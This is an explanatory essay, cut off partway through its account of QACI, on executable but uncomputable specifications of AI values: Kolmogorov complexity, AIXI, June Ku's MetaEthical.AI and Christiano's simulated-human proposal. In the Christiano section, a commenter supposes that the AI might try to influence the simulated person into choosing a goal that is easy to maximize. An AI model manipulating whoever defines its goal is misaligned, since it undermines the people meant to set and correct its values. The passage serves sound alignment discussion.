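# What an executable but uncomputable specification of values can establish

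## Exact definitions that no computer can evaluate

A specification of values is a statement of what an AI system should pursue. Most are written in ordinary words, which someone has to interpret before an engineer can build anything from them. A few researchers have instead written theirs as program code or complete mathematics. The best-known cases are MetaEthical.AI, June Ku's program for deriving values from models of human brains; Paul Christiano's 2012 definition of a goal in terms of what a simulated person would conclude given ample time to think; and QACI, a later, similar proposal. All three take their style from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Each defines the right goal as the result of a calculation that a computer without limits could carry out but no physical computer could.

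It is easy to misjudge what follows from that, because a calculation can be out of reach for quite different reasons.

### Uncomputable, intractable, underspecified

A function is uncomputable if no program, however long it runs, returns the correct value for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. If some program H could, we could write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is false, so H cannot exist.

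Computability is defined for whole functions, not single answers. A given program either stops on a given input or does not, so one of two trivial programs, the one that prints "stops" or the one that prints "runs forever", gives the right answer, but nobody has a general way to tell which. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, make the corresponding point about an AIXI agent with a fixed lifetime. Such an agent can behave in only finitely many ways, so its best policy fits into a finite table that some program prints, which makes the policy technically computable. A finite description of human values, if one exists, would be computable in the same sense, but that does not help anyone find it.

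Perfect chess is computable but intractable. A short program could play it by following every legal move and every reply to the end of every possible game, then working backwards, but this would take more computation than any physical computer could perform. Leike and Hutter list chess, go and backgammon among the problems that infinite computation would make trivial. With about 30 legal moves in each position and games of 80 moves, counting both players, the chess tree has 30^80 branches, or roughly 10^118.

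Hutter (2003) observed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make optimal chess trivial but not driving, because defining the driving problem is already a challenge. Suppose a programmer scores each journey as the minutes saved minus ten times the passenger's discomfort, but leaves "discomfort" as a function for someone to fill in later. The score is underspecified because the discomfort function has no definition, so even an infinitely fast computer would halt with an error when it reached that function.

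Better hardware or a cleverer algorithm may help with an intractable problem, and an approximation may replace an uncomputable function. Neither helps with an underspecified term such as "discomfort", because a person has to decide what the word should mean. A long specification can have all three defects in different places, and much of the dispute over exact specifications of values is about whether some of their inputs are underspecified even though the code is otherwise complete.

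### Kolmogorov complexity

In AIXI and its relatives, uncomputability usually enters through a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it; Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes it as the length of the "ultimately compressed version of a file". For a string of bits x and a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program,

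$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because nothing much shorter than the record itself will reproduce them.

An object's complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Putting an interpreter in front of a program written in one language turns it into a program in another, so the object's complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter. This hardly matters for a long file, but for short objects the interpreter may be longer than the difference in complexity being measured.

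No program computes K. A proof in *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words can name", itself a phrase of twelve words. Suppose a 100,000-bit routine computed K. A 1,000-bit loop could then use it to go through the whole numbers in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. Such a number must exist, because there are infinitely many numbers but only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits. Together, the routine and the loop would make a 101,000-bit program that prints a number no program under a million bits can print, so the routine cannot exist. The same argument rules out longer routines, because the threshold can always be raised, and writing down a larger threshold takes only a few more bits.

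The obvious way to compute K is to run all programs in order of length and stop at the first that outputs x. But the search eventually reaches a program that runs forever, and there is no general way to tell that a program will never stop. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* notes that K would be easy to compute with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that always decides correctly whether a program stops. The search could then skip the programs that run forever.

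Without the oracle, one can still approach K(x) from above. The search starts with a program that contains x and prints it. It then runs many programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, gradually adding longer ones, and records the shortest that has printed x so far. The length of that program is the current estimate, which might fall from 1,020 bits to 640 and then to 212. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but the search never shows that it has done so, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x and stop. An ordinary file compressor also gives an upper bound, though a cruder one.

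*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls a function lower semicomputable if some program produces estimates that never decrease and converge to the true value, and upper semicomputable if its negative is lower semicomputable. K is upper semicomputable. If it were also lower semicomputable, one could bound its value between a rising and a falling estimate and know when to stop, which the proof above rules out.

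### The universal prior

An agent that learns needs some opinion about what it will observe before it has observed anything. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed one that prefers simple explanations. Put random bits, from fair coin flips, into a universal computer as its program. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

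The weight 2^(-ℓ(p)) is the probability that coin flips produce the program p, which is ℓ(p) bits long. A particular three-bit program has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, and each further bit halves the probability. In a toy example, a computer has only three programs, none of which is the beginning of another, and an observer has seen the bits 0101.

| Program | Length | Weight | What it prints | Share of the weight after 0101 |
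|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 01 over and over: 01010101… | 8/11 |
| 11001 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010, then only ones: 01011111… | 2/11 |
| 100110 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 01011 over and over: 0101101011… | 1/11 |

All three programs fit the data. The shortest predicts that the next bit is 0 and the others predict 1, so the observer expects a 0 with probability 8/11, about 73 per cent. The observer learns only by eliminating programs that predict wrongly, so if a 1 arrives, it eliminates the shortest program. The other two keep their relative weights and now hold 2/3 and 1/3 of the total.

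On a real universal computer, the sum runs over infinitely many programs. It is uncomputable because no algorithm can decide in general which of the programs that have not yet printed x ever will. The estimate approaches the sum from below, rising as more programs print x. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1" add up to less than the probability of x. Wyeth and Hutter note that no algorithm can filter these programs out. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, or as ignorance about what comes next.

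The prior is attractive despite all this because of a theorem of Solomonoff's, which Hutter reproduces in his 2003 introduction. If a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, the expected squared errors of the universal prior's predictions, summed over an endless sequence, come to at most ½ ln 2 × K(μ), apart from a constant. For a law of nature that takes 1,000 bits to write down, this is about 347. Because the total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the expected squared errors must shrink towards zero for any computable μ.

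### The AIXI equation

AIXI joins this way of learning to a way of choosing. The agent lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k and then receives an observation o_k, such as a camera image, and a reward r_k, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole rule for choosing an action into one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big(r_k+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

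The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program that might be the agent's environment, and 2^(-ℓ(q)) is its weight under the universal prior. The last sum includes only programs that, given the actions a_1 to a_m, output exactly the observations and rewards o_1r_1 to o_mr_m. Some of these observations and rewards have already occurred, so every program that contradicts the agent's past is excluded, as in the toy example. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. The alternating max and Σ signs describe a plan in which the agent takes the best available action in every future cycle (max) and averages over everything the environment might then return (Σ). Their order matters because a later choice can depend on what the agent has seen by then. The arg max selects the first action of the best plan.

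Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle with two candidate environments left, one of 3 bits and one of 5, which it weights by 1/8 and 1/32. In the shorter one, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. In the longer one, going left earns nothing and going right earns 3. Going left is then worth 1/8 × 1, or 4/32, and going right is worth 1/32 × 3, or 3/32, so AIXI goes left. If going right in the longer environment earned 5, AIXI would go right, even though that environment is less probable.

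Once the computer U, the lifetime m and finite sets of possible actions and percepts are fixed, the equation determines what the agent does, apart from ties between equally good actions. Hutter contrasts this with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. In the terms used above, AIXI is uncomputable but not underspecified. It is uncomputable because the last sum again depends on what programs would output with no limit on their running time. Hutter calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

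Hutter's 2003 introduction also describes AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs of up to l bits and allows each of them a time t per cycle. Its running time grows as t × 2^l, which makes it intractable. At l = 1,000, a very modest length for a model of the world, the factor 2^l is about 10^301. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still names the uncomputability of AIXI, and of the measure of intelligence based on it, as the main difficulty, and adds that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence.

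### Goals in the same style

The equation defines exactly how the agent learns and plans, but not what is worth pursuing. The reward is a number that comes from outside, and whoever controls it has to know what to reward. Wyeth and Hutter therefore replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of actions and percepts, with higher numbers for histories the agent should prefer. They give AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, as one reason to let a user specify the utility function separately from the rest of the agent. This leaves open which function the user should write.

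People who try to specify an AI's values directly soon need words like "harm" and "flourishing", which philosophers still dispute, and a list of good things is likely to leave something out. The alternative is indirect normativity, which the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Indirect normativity* describes as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to, for instance, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The designers then only need to know a procedure for finding out what is good. But describing the procedure also takes words like "rational" and "idealized", and a machine that has to interpret them may choose a reading the designers never intended. To avoid this, some people want to replace every such word with mathematics, so that nothing is left to interpret. Idealized procedures are enormous, however. A researcher can define the outcome of a million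 years of someone's reflection in a few lines, but nobody can calculate it.

### What "executable" means here

A definition of this kind is executable if it is written in a language with fixed semantics, so that an unlimited computer with the right inputs would return an answer. The text must parse, which a compiler can check. Its types must fit, so that a routine that expects a list of brain models never receives a single number. It must also denote a value, meaning that the rules of the language determine the output, whether or not any machine can produce it. For example, the definition f(n) = 1 − f(n), where f takes and returns whole numbers, parses and its types fit, but it denotes nothing because no whole number equals one minus itself.

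K(*Hamlet*) is exactly defined. The text of the play, in a fixed edition and encoding, is a string, and K assigns each string a single whole number. A compressor gives an upper bound on K(*Hamlet*), but nobody knows its exact value. Even a correct guess could not be confirmed by running all the shorter programs and waiting for them to stop, because some might never stop.

An "unlimited" computer also has to be more than fast. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has unlimited time and memory but cannot compute K. To run a definition containing K, an unlimited computer would also need something like the halting oracle. Calling such a definition executable is therefore a claim about its meaning, namely that the text leaves nothing for a person to fill in, provided that the inputs really are what their names suggest.

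Programmers usually check whether a program does what they wanted by running it. The author of an executable but uncomputable specification can run small parts of it on small inputs, but will never see what the whole program returns for the real world. What does the author learn from writing such a program?

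## MetaEthical.AI: values derived from a model of the brain

June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, released MetaEthical.AI in 2019. The program takes models of human brains and returns a utility function for an AI to maximize. In the post that introduced it, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she summed it up as "AIXI for Friendliness", friendliness being an older word for alignment. Ku's program defines a goal, which AIXI leaves open, but does not specify what sort of agent pursues it.

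She derived the goal from brains to avoid relying on a hand-written list of ethical principles. The program therefore has to work out from neurons alone what a person is thinking about and which standards that person would apply on reflection. To do this, it needs philosophical theories of metasemantics, the study of what makes a thought refer to one thing rather than another, and metaethics, the study of what makes anything right or valuable.

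Ku wrote MetaEthical.AI in setlX, a little-known programming language with a clear meaning in set theory. She had much more experience programming than writing mathematics, and she wanted a compiler to catch her errors. Later in 2019 she wrote an outline of the same theory in English, which she summarized in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*.

### From brain models to a utility function

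The main function, metaethical_ai_u, takes a model w of the world and a set bs of models of adult human brains. All of these are causal Markov models. A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from those of its direct causes. One can set a variable by hand and calculate what would follow. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one, so applying a single transition rule repeatedly generates the whole causal history. In a brain model, the variables might record which neurons are firing, and the rule would determine which fire next.

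Ku assumes that these models are complete down to a low level and that computation is unlimited. Ku imagined an oracle that has the models, but thought that whole brain emulations (simulations detailed enough to behave like particular brains) would probably also work. Critics have objected that much of the difficulty already lies in these inputs.

In shorthand, the calculation is

$$u = W\big(\{E_w(R(D(b))) : b \in bs\}\big).$$

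For each brain b, D finds the decision algorithm that the brain runs, which is a model of the person's beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing. R gives the utility function that this person would reach by better reasoning. E_w restates that function in terms of events in the world w, and W merges the restated functions for all the brains into one.

MetaEthical.AI's code models the machinery of human brains and returns a utility function that any sufficiently capable maximizer could in principle adopt. These inputs and output suggest that a commenter on the post *formal alignment what it is and some proposals* misread it as describing the machinery of the AI itself. On that reading, the safety of the goal would depend on which agent pursued it.

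### Choosing a decision algorithm

Suppose Ana is a smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes. In a drastically simplified model of her brain, neuron cluster A fires when a craving comes on, and cluster B fires when she has seen cigarettes in the drawer. Cluster C fires one moment after A and B have fired together, and makes her hand open the drawer. The program receives only the firing patterns and the transition rule, not these English descriptions.

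It then looks for a decision algorithm that fits. The algorithm has decision states, which contain credences (degrees of belief) and preferences, and a rule that maps each state to a decision. An implementation function f translates brain states into decision states. For Ana, f might translate A's firing as a preference for some outcome x, B's firing as a high credence that act y would bring about x, and C's firing as the decision to do y.

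A translation is acceptable only if two routes from a brain state to a decision always arrive at the same place. One route lets the brain run for a moment and then translates the result. The other translates first and then applies the decision algorithm's own rule. If T is the brain's transition rule and G the decision algorithm's, then for every brain state b

$$f(T(b)) = G(f(b)).$$

Mathematicians say that the two routes commute. If A and B are both firing in Ana's brain, C fires next, and f translates this as the decision to do y. Translating first gives an agent who prefers x and believes that y would bring it about, and such an agent also decides to do y. If only A is firing, C does not fire, and an agent who prefers x but sees no way to get it does not decide to do y. The match has to hold for all possible inputs, including many that Ana will never meet, so a coincidental match over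 one afternoon is not enough.

Ku took this part of the theory from the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. She combined it with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a system by attributing to it the beliefs and desires that would make its behaviour reasonable. She needed Dennett's idea because the commuting condition alone leaves far too many candidates.

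One could, for instance, give every brain state a separate decision state and copy the brain's transition table. The mapping would commute perfectly with the transitions, but the "decision algorithm" would only relabel the brain's states. The outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* therefore includes compression among its criteria, meaning that the decision algorithm should give a much shorter account of the brain's transition rule. Kolmogorov complexity is the natural measure of this.

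Compression alone would favor the opposite trick. Suppose f maps every brain state to one decision state, "idle", which always leads back to itself. The routes commute and the algorithm is extremely short, but it explains nothing that Ana does. Ku's criterion of ambition, that the decision algorithm should explain as much as possible, counts against it.

Another bad candidate swaps belief and desire, treating A's firing as the credence and B's as the preference. The decision is the same, since C still fires only when both A and B do. But when Ana looks into an empty drawer, B stops firing while A continues. On the swapped reading, she has then kept her belief despite the evidence and lost her desire because of it. The original reading better satisfies Ku's requirement that the decision algorithm be probabilistically coherent, including with the causal models that the agent itself represents.

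The remaining criterion is instrumental rationality, which means choosing what serves one's utility functions. Ku allows an agent to have both a first-order utility function, which ranks outcomes such as having a cigarette, and higher-order ones, which concern what to value or how to decide. Suppose Ana smokes, but also throws away half-full packets and avoids the friends she used to smoke with. If she had only one utility function, either her smoking or her throwing away packets would be a mistake, depending on whether it ranked smoking low or high. Both make sense if she has a first-order preference for cigarettes and a higher-order preference to be rid of that preference.

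Philosophers call this kind of interpretation charitable, and *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* makes maximizing charity part of the selection. But charity can conflict with compression, which is also a criterion. One could make each of Ana's slips rational by adding a preference for making exactly that slip at that moment, but each addition lengthens the algorithm. The program selects the candidate that best satisfies all the criteria overall, so its choice depends on how they are weighted.

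### What the symbols refer to

Nothing so far connects the symbol x with cigarettes, because the same firing patterns and decision algorithm would also fit someone who craves chocolate and keeps it in a drawer. Ku treats the decision algorithm as the syntax of a person's thoughts and builds the meaning of those thoughts separately, starting from sense data.

A sense datum, such as the smell of smoke at a particular moment, refers to its own occurrence. Ku treats this self-reference as a primitive, which means it isn't defined in terms of anything else. All other content consists of logical and causal combinations of sense data. Ana's x might then mean "whatever causes this smell, that taste and the relief a few seconds later".

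The program still needs grounds for interpreting x as the cause of the sensations rather than the sensations themselves. Ku thinks that the simplest systems with beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states, and that an agent comes to refer to external things through the way it reasons. If x were just the smell, Ana would be content with a spray that imitates it. If she reasons that spraying the scent around the room will not put a cigarette in the drawer, she is treating the smell as an effect, in line with Pearl's rule that intervening on an effect does not change its cause. Interpreting x as "the cause of this smell" then explains her brain's behaviour better than interpreting it as "this smell".

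One reader objected that a brain's goals also depend on what the brain is connected to. The metal spring in a thermostat bends the same way whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, so nobody could tell from the spring alone what the thermostat is for. Ku accepts that what a term refers to depends on the world, but holds that there is more to meaning than reference. A term also has an intension, which is roughly a function from each possible world to what the term refers to there. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals in the actual world, yet differ in meaning because some possible animals have only one of the organs.

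Ana's x has a single intension in this sense. In the actual world, x picks out rolled tobacco. If someone had wired her nerves to a machine that produced the same sensations, x would pick out something in the machine. The program needs both models partly because the brain model supplies the function and the world model supplies the world to apply it to.

### The values a person would reach

The program has to return a single utility function for Ana, who both wants cigarettes and wants not to want them. Ku calls this her rational utility function and defines it as the one her decision algorithm would arrive at if it made more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. These decisions are higher-order ones, about what to value or how to decide, and they are optimal if they maximize higher-order utility. If Ana's standard is to want only what she can endorse after thinking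 about her health and her children, a decision to give up the craving is closer to optimal than one to indulge it.

A "distortion" here is any change in a person's values that does not come from satisfying that person's higher-order criteria. Ku expects noise, biases and mere associations to be the usual causes, but they are not part of the definition. Whether a change is a distortion therefore depends on how it came about. If Ana loses her craving because a stomach bug has left her nauseated by smoke, that is a distortion, even though she wanted to lose it. It would not be one if she had lost the craving by thinking it through and judging it by her own standards.

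A reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste, and that people's distortions are much of what makes them unique. Ku replied that she was not measuring people against a universal norm, since for the most part she does not believe in norms that hold for all agents. She expects people's norms to overlap a good deal because of their shared evolution, and to differ subtly because of their development and surroundings. Even a norm that two people share can preserve their individuality if it takes their present state into account.

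Ku also distinguished distorted values from rejected ones, such as a criterion that Ana considers and then gives up. A rejected criterion is more like a provisional reason that other reasons overrule. To judge one criterion, however, a person has to use another, or else one that applies to itself. Ku does not specify what the criteria contain, and the program only identifies whatever higher-order utility functions a brain has. Unofficially, she suspects that in humans these functions amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements support one another.

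Ku first tried to extract these criteria from the brain and apply them directly. She later concluded that brains are too messy for this and that the program could only simulate many continuations of a person and aggregate the results. A continuation is one way the person might go on from the present state, and each ends with its own utility function. Because some stray far from the original, the final specification weights all possible continuations by how optimal their higher-order decisions are, how likely they are, and what Ku calls agential identity. Agential identity, which she compares to personal identity, is the lack of distortion along the way. This weight is meant to make the program find Ana's own dispositions and not a stranger's.

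Suppose Ana had only four continuations, with the invented weights below, and that the program multiplied the weights together.

| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it through and stops wanting cigarettes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 55.4% |
| She puts the question off and goes on wanting them | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 41.6% |
| Evenings with smokers tie the craving to good company | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 2.9% |
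| A head injury removes the craving and many other values | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

Weighted by likelihood alone, the futures in which Ana still wants to smoke outweigh the others by 79 to 21. With all the weights applied, the futures in which she does not want to smoke have 55.5 per cent of the total, so her rational utility function ranks not smoking above smoking. But this result is fragile. If she were half as likely to think the question through, and correspondingly more likely to put it off, smoking would rank higher, with about 65 per cent. As long as likelihood counts, the exact weighting determines whether a person's inertia or her standards decide the ranking.

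Ku has made a similar complaint about Christiano's proposal, which simulates an entire person. She asks whether the simulated person would grow wiser or stagnate in their moral blind spots, perhaps slowly going insane in such strange circumstances. She thinks it would be cleaner to understand normative reasoning precisely and extrapolate from that alone. But her own program also simulates whole brains, including their biases, so the advantage she claims depends on the weights for optimality and agential identity. If those weights are wrong, the biases she hoped to exclude will still affect the result.

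### Merging the results

Two people's rational utility functions are not yet comparable, because each refers to outcomes in that person's own mental expressions. Ana represents something as x, and her neighbour may represent the same thing as "the stuff that drifts in through my window". Ku therefore restates each function extensionally, in terms of the events in the world that its expressions refer to. Both functions then rank the same things, such as smoke from a particular balcony on a particular evening.

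A social welfare function then combines them. Economists use this term for a rule that turns many people's preferences into a single ranking, and Ku suggests thinking of it as finding a centre of gravity among them. One way to make this exact is to choose the ranking that disagrees with the individual rankings on as few pairs of outcomes as possible, where the outcomes might be smoking indoors, smoking on the balcony and not smoking.

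| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, after the previous step | Not smoking | Balcony | Indoors |
| Her neighbour | Not smoking | Indoors | Balcony |
| A contented smoker | Balcony | Indoors | Not smoking |

Ana's ranking differs from her neighbour's on one pair and from the contented smoker's on two, for a total of three disagreements. Every other ranking has at least four, so the program chooses Ana's as the common ranking. If it had used her craving instead of her rational utility function, her ranking might have matched the contented smoker's, and that ranking would then have won two to one.

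In this first version, the functions ranked outcomes but not gambles between them. Ku acknowledged this mistake after a reader pointed it out. The same reader noted that treating two outcomes as one changes the distances between people's rankings, and therefore the compromise. Ku answered that she was assuming a given division of the world into outcomes, perhaps supplied by an oracle or by the AI's own model of the world.

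### What Ku claimed for the code

When a reader suggested that the code contained steps nobody knew how to carry out, Ku asked for an example of a specific function. The only uncomputable part she knew of was calculating Kolmogorov complexity, and she thought some finite approximation could replace it. She wrote that the rest should be computable, though its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

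A model of ten neurons, each either on or off, has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. Even if the decision algorithm had only two decision states, there would be 2^1024, or about 10^308, ways to translate the model's states into them. Searching every translation is therefore infeasible even for models far smaller than a brain. In the terms of the previous section, most of MetaEthical.AI is intractable and one component is uncomputable.

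The approximation matters because the program uses complexity to choose between rival accounts of a brain. Suppose the better account has a true complexity of 300 bits and its rival 310, but a file compressor reduces them to 420 and 400 bits. Both figures are correct upper bounds, but they rank the accounts in the wrong order. If the accounts were otherwise equal, the program would choose the rival, which might attribute different values to the brain.

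Ku hoped that the code would turn philosophical problems into what *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* calls "merely" engineering problems. She explains there that she does not necessarily trust civilization to get philosophy right but thinks it is quite good at well-defined technical problems. She describes a similar shift in her own work on the code. In the early stages, she often started on a component that seemed easy to define and then found that it needed more philosophical work. Over time the gaps she found became merely technical, and eventually she found none, although automated tests later revealed more bugs.

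Ku did not expect anyone to run the program as written. An eventual AI would use heuristics and whatever data it had about people, and she thought the specification would give it an accurate concept of what it was approximating. If that concept is the right one, most of the remaining work on such an AI would be engineering. A compiler cannot check whether Ku's definition of lack of distortion captures what it takes for Ana to remain herself. Ku called the code a scaffold and accepted that people who disagreed with one component might substitute a different philosophical theory.

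In April 2021 Ku posted a 25-minute talk about the project, with questions from the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong. In July 2026 Ku's profile on the forum LessWrong listed no later post on MetaEthical.AI, and there appears to be no later paper.

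## Three other exact specifications: Christiano's simulated human, QACI and PreDCA

MetaEthical.AI depends on theories of belief, reference and rational choice, so anyone who rejects those theories has reason to distrust its output. An earlier specification, published in 2012 by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, assumes much less about ethics because it leaves the philosophy to a simulated person. A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk, *25 min talk on metaethical.ai with questions from Stuart*, liked Christiano's design for that reason. QACI and PreDCA also start from a person, QACI from what the person would write on a computer and PreDCA from what the person's behaviour achieves.

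### Christiano's simulated human

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) called his proposal the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He would have liked more philosophical insight before writing such a definition, but he thought catastrophe was near enough to justify delegating the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule", as he put it in the link post *formalizing value extrapolation*.

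The construction has two parts, H and T. H is a mathematical description of how one particular person responds to what they see. T is a computer with unlimited time and memory.

To define H, researchers first record data D about the person, such as brain scans or a long series of inputs and responses. H is then the simplest model that fits the recordings. In the notation used for Kolmogorov complexity,

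$$H = \arg\min_p\,\{\ell(p) : p \text{ reproduces } D\}.$$

Suppose the recordings show a woman called Mei answering typed questions. A table of her questions and answers would fit the recordings, but it would be nearly as long as they are and couldn't answer a new question. A program that reproduces what happens in Mei's head would also fit, and its length stays the same however many questions she answers. If the recordings are long enough, this program should be shorter than the table, and H can then respond to situations that Mei never met. Nobody has to build the program, because the formula specifies it.

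Critics worried that a slightly wrong model of a mind would behave nothing like the person. Christiano answered in *What is paul-boxing?* that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes predictions that the data contradict. He added that other methods had mostly superseded the model-fitting step. He thought the more important idea was to see what a person would actually conclude in a favourable environment, which he called "explicit" extrapolation.

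T is easier to define. The standard definition of a Turing machine with an input tape is enough, or a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. The person and the computer then take turns. In shorthand,

$$y_n = H(x_1,\ldots,x_n), \qquad x_{n+1} = T(y_1,\ldots,y_n),$$

where x_n is what Mei sees on turn n and y_n is what she types in reply. The exchange may last for millions of simulated years. It ends when she submits a number, and the AI's utility U is that number.

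If Mei accidentally starts a program that never stops, she never sees another screen and U has no value. A time limit of a million years per program would prevent this, but Christiano wanted her to be able to run programs of any length eventually. A commenter suggested giving T an instruction that solves the halting problem in one step. Mei could then check each program before running it, but the definition would need an oracle as well as unlimited speed.

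U is a single number, not a function that assigns a number to each possible world. It takes no input, but its value can still depend on how an AI behaves. Similarly, the number of games that a certain chess program wins in a fully specified tournament is fixed, yet it is higher if the program plays well. Mei can use T to simulate worlds like ours, find the AI in them, watch what it does and submit a high number only if she approves. An AI that understood this would have a reason to do what she would approve of. Christiano hoped that this would give the simulated person detailed control. She could, for instance, reward the AI for replacing itself with a different kind of agent.

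The same dependence might let the AI influence Mei, and one commenter worried that it would try to make her settle on a definition that is easy to maximize. The reply was that she should not run or consult the AI before she understands it, as with any other dangerous AI. But she cannot ignore it forever, because the AI has nothing to work towards if its behaviour never affects the number.

Much also depends on what happens to Mei in the simulation. One reader expected that a person shut in a box to answer a moral question would grow resentful or mentally ill and might answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first create a pleasant workplace and colleagues. But he conceded that Mei would soon realize she was in a hypothetical situation, and that this might change her views about whether people in hypothetical situations matter. Another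 reader objected that no moral person would search through simulated worlds to find Earth, because many of those worlds would contain terrible suffering. If Mei refused to search them, she would need another way to connect her number with the AI's actions.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects to the model itself. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the simulation, but people who have never been hungry may lack the empathy their ethics depends on. Every such choice is therefore implicitly an ethical one. Defining H as the simplest model of the data removes some of these choices, such as whether to include hunger. Someone still has to choose the person, the recordings and what the simulated body feels during a million years at a terminal.

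### QACI: locating a question and its answer

QACI, pronounced "quashy", stands for question-answer counterfactual interval, as *the QACI alignment plan* explains. Suppose someone stores a file, the question q, on a laptop, and Omar reads it and saves an answer within the following week. QACI mathematically defines what Omar would have saved if the laptop had contained a different question. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson wrote out the definition in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023) at Orthogonal, a European non-profit that made QACI its main agenda when it was founded.

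QACI's definition describes whole universes and picks out two files in them. It contains no model of Omar's brain, and he comes in only because he is part of the universe between the first file and the second. A reply under *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* argues that a file with a causal connection to a human is easier to point to than a physical thing such as a diamond. The drawback is that the human decides everything, so if Omar wanted as many diamonds as possible, QACI would define a diamond-maximizing goal.

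The formulas begin with a set Ω of world-states, each a complete snapshot of some universe. One distribution, Ω_α, assigns weights to possible initial states α. Another, Ω^→_α(ω), assigns weights to the states that may follow a given state ω. Leake and Persson suggest using the configurations of a universal quantum Turing machine as snapshots. Since the machine is universal, at least one initial tape makes it compute the physics of our universe.

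A state n steps into the future gets a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)². After a million steps this is about 10^−12. If the weight halved at each step instead, it would be about 10^−301,030, and a planet that formed billions of years after the beginning of its universe would hardly count.

The next ingredient is a distribution K⁻ that gives more weight to simpler objects. One definition that Leake and Persson suggest is

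$$K^-(x) \propto \sum_{i,n\,:\,\mathrm{UTM}(i,n)=x} \frac{1}{\big(2^{|i|}\,(n+1)\big)^2},$$

where i is a program of |i| bits and UTM(i, n) is what a universal Turing machine running i has on its tape after n steps. A ten-bit program that has x on the tape after 99 steps adds about 10^−10 to the sum. Long programs and late steps add so little that, for ordinary strings of bits, a computer could approximate the sum to any accuracy. The universal prior does not allow this, because it has no penalty for running time. QACI is uncomputable anyway, because it applies K⁻ to programs that stop on every input, and no algorithm can identify these in general.

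The location function, Loc, requires those programs. It finds a file inside a snapshot of a universe and defines what replacing that file would mean, using a decoder f and an encoder g. Suppose a very small universe is in the state 00101110, and the file is 101, in the third to fifth places. The decoder f splits the state into the file and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ. The encoder g puts a file and τ back together. Given 011 and the same τ, it returns 00011110, the same universe with a different file. A pair of f and g counts only if f correctly reads back every file of that length that g could write.

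Many pairs meet this condition, and Loc adds up their weights. For a file b of n bits, the weight of a location γ is

$$\mathrm{Loc}_n(\alpha,\delta,b,\xi)(\gamma)=\sum_{f,g,\omega,b'} K^-(f,g\mid\xi)\;\delta(\omega)\;2^{-n}\;\frac{\mathrm{SimilarPasts}_\alpha(\omega,\,g(b',\tau))}{R(g)+R(f)}.$$

The function γ takes any n-bit file and returns the world-state that contains that file in place of b. The factor K⁻(f, g | ξ) favours simple decoders and encoders. The string ξ holds information that several searches can share, such as how to read the memory of a particular laptop, so that each search only has to add a date and a memory range.

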